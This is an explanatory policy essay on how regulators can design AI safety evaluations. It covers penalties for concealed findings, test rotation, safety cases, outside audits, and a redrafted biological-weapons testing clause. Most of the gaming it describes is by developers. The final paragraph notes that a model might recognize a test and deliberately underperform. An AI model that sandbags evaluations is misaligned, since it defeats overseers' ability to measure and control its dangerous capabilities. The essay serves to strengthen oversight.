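Regulators should penalize developers for concealing bad findings rather than for having them, because a developer that expects a fine for every weakness it discovers will search less thoroughly. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from concealment after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If hiding a result saves a developer $50 million and the regulator would discover this one time in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million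 per violation, which at the same odds would deter only concealment worth less than $100,000, leaving aside reputational damage. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

### Where the remedies conflict

Keeping test items secret protects them but also hides their faults. OpenAI's examples of unfair tasks are convincing because readers can look at the tasks. In a hidden test, the same faults could go unnoticed for years. One compromise is to let independent reviewers inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the items once the test is retired. Outsiders would still discover a faulty test only after regulators had relied on it.

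Rotation makes it harder to treat developers equally. A model that would have passed in March may fail in April because the questions have changed, and score equating only partly solves this. A company that loses access to a market because its model scored two points too low could reasonably challenge in court how the scores were equated. A regulator can reduce such disputes by running the old and new editions together for a while and accepting a pass on either, but this leaves the old edition exposed for longer.

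An evaluator needs freedom to pursue unexpected findings, while a developer needs to know what the law requires before it spends heavily on training. Regulators can specify the claim the developer must support, the standard of proof and the time limit, and leave the method open. They can also publish a practice set that shows the subject and difficulty of the questions. The developer would then know what it had to achieve without knowing the exact questions.

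Good uplift trials take longer than developers now wait before a release. A regulator could grant temporary permission based on quick tests and tighten it later if a trial produced bad results. For a model whose weights will be public, the regulator would have to require the trial results before release.

### Naming a test, a procedure or an argument

The simplest rule names a test and a pass mark. Developers know in advance what counts, courts can check the result, and small companies without lawyers face the same requirement as large ones. The European road test for nitrogen oxides shows that this approach can produce large improvements when the test closely matches the goal. In AI, however, tests stop being useful faster than officials can replace them. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. In that time, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench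 Verified and stopped reporting scores on it. Naming a test in a rule therefore encourages leaks of the test and practice on it, and then leads to extremal errors when nobody updates the rule.

A rule can instead name a procedure for choosing and running tests, as most of the EU Code does. The procedure can stay the same while the tests change, and an inspector can check whether the developer followed it without settling every scientific dispute. But tidy documents could become the proxy for careful work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code, with some material from SB 53. It could help a company that has never written such a framework, but if many companies copied it, regulators would see well-organized frameworks that revealed little about how each company tests its models. The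 Code also defines "best practice" by what developers accept, so the standard could weaken if they all adopted less demanding methods. Its "state of the art" requirement partly guards against this because it goes beyond best practice.

The third approach requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer must explain why a score is evidence about the danger, which the other approaches can leave unexamined. The developer can also combine results from a written test, a red-team exercise and an uplift trial, and explain what each one misses. The Code adopts part of this approach by requiring reports that justify the decision to release a model and state when that justification would no longer hold.

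Safety cases reward persuasion. A developer knows its model better than the regulator does, and can choose favorable evidence and omit awkward questions. Even honest authors may start from the conclusion that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers involved. The people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record. Regulators can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue the opposite case, with access to the same evidence.

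The best choice probably depends on how many companies the rule covers. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected only about 5 to 15 developers to fall under it, few enough for officials to read every argument closely. They also supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. For those developers, a safety case with compulsory minimum procedures seems best, with test scores used as evidence rather than as the decision. Thousands of companies may sell high-risk systems, too many for officials to examine each argument in depth, so named tests with expiry dates are more practical for them. No study has compared the three approaches for AI, so this recommendation rests on the strengths and weaknesses above.

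### Proposals for outside auditing

Safety cases and procedures both depend on someone who can check them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors verify developers' claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They could inspect models' internals, interview staff and check how the company divides its computing power. This last check could reveal the kind of distortion Campbell warned about, for instance if a company had moved most of its safety budget to whatever its auditors measured.

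They recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra checks after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing systems. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

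They acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. The levels could also become targets. A company might advertise that it had reached level two, and auditors might compete to award that level with as little disruption to the company as possible. The proposed supervisor is meant to prevent this, but it would need to repeat some audits itself, because an auditor's paperwork, like a developer's, can look in order even when the work behind it is poor.

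In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would be enough time for serious red-teaming, but it would barely cover the eight weeks of laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's, leaving little time for recruitment or analysis.

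David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their advantage. The concern is reasonable, since compulsory testing costs a small developer proportionately more, and a company that helps design the tests can prepare for them early. Safety advocates, by contrast, considered a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress in October too weak. Under that bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, a regulator would struggle to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

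### Redrafting a sample clause

Suppose a legislator wants to keep models from spreading knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and writes this rule:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall show that it scores no more than 40% on the Public Hazard Test.

The test has 200 questions with four possible answers each, so a model that knows about a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest would score 40%. As in the earlier example of a public hazard test, the developer can pass by suppressing only those 200 answers. The developer can also test with refusals switched on, make little effort to elicit the model's full ability, or submit the least capable version. The clause has no expiry date, so a pass would still count after an update made the model more capable.

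A better version fixes the claim and who makes each choice:

Under one possible standard for biological weapons risk, a developer must submit a reasoned argument before release that its model would not materially help anyone make a biological weapon, and must list the conditions under which the argument would fail. The developer must also lodge a fingerprint of the final model. The regulator then draws an evaluator by lot, and the evaluator draws at least 400 questions from a pool that the developer has not seen and may not record. The evaluator must switch off the model's refusals, give it brief practice on similar material, and elicit its abilities at least as well as a capable attacker could. The test supports the developer's argument only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the score is below 40%. A developer that misses this limit may rely on an uplift trial, or on safeguards that a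 red team chosen by the regulator has tested. The developer must disclose every evaluation it has run on this subject, including abandoned ones, and commits an offense by concealing any, though not by getting an unfavorable result. Permission lapses after six months, when one of the listed conditions occurs, or when the model changes materially. If the regulator retires the test, the developer is treated as having missed the limit.

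The developer that suppressed 200 answers would now score about 84% on the new questions and fail. With 400 questions, a model has to score about 36% or less to satisfy paragraph 4. With 50 questions, it would have to score about 29% or less, so the developer would gain nothing from a shorter test even if the clause allowed one.

Paragraph 4 includes alternatives because a written test probably overstates the danger from novices, as the two uplift studies suggest. The alternatives are also the easiest part of the clause to exploit. A developer could propose an uplift trial with an endpoint so difficult that nobody reaches it, or safeguards that work only against familiar attacks. The regulator would therefore have to approve the trial's design in advance and apply the same kind of upper limit to its result.

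The redraft also costs more because the regulator needs a large pool of hazardous questions, people with clearance to write them, and secure computers on which to run the model. A model that recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms might still pass if the practice in paragraph 3 doesn't bring out what it knows. The evaluator could check for this by asking for the same knowledge within ordinary laboratory work, but no wording can guarantee that the model won't recognize this as a test too.
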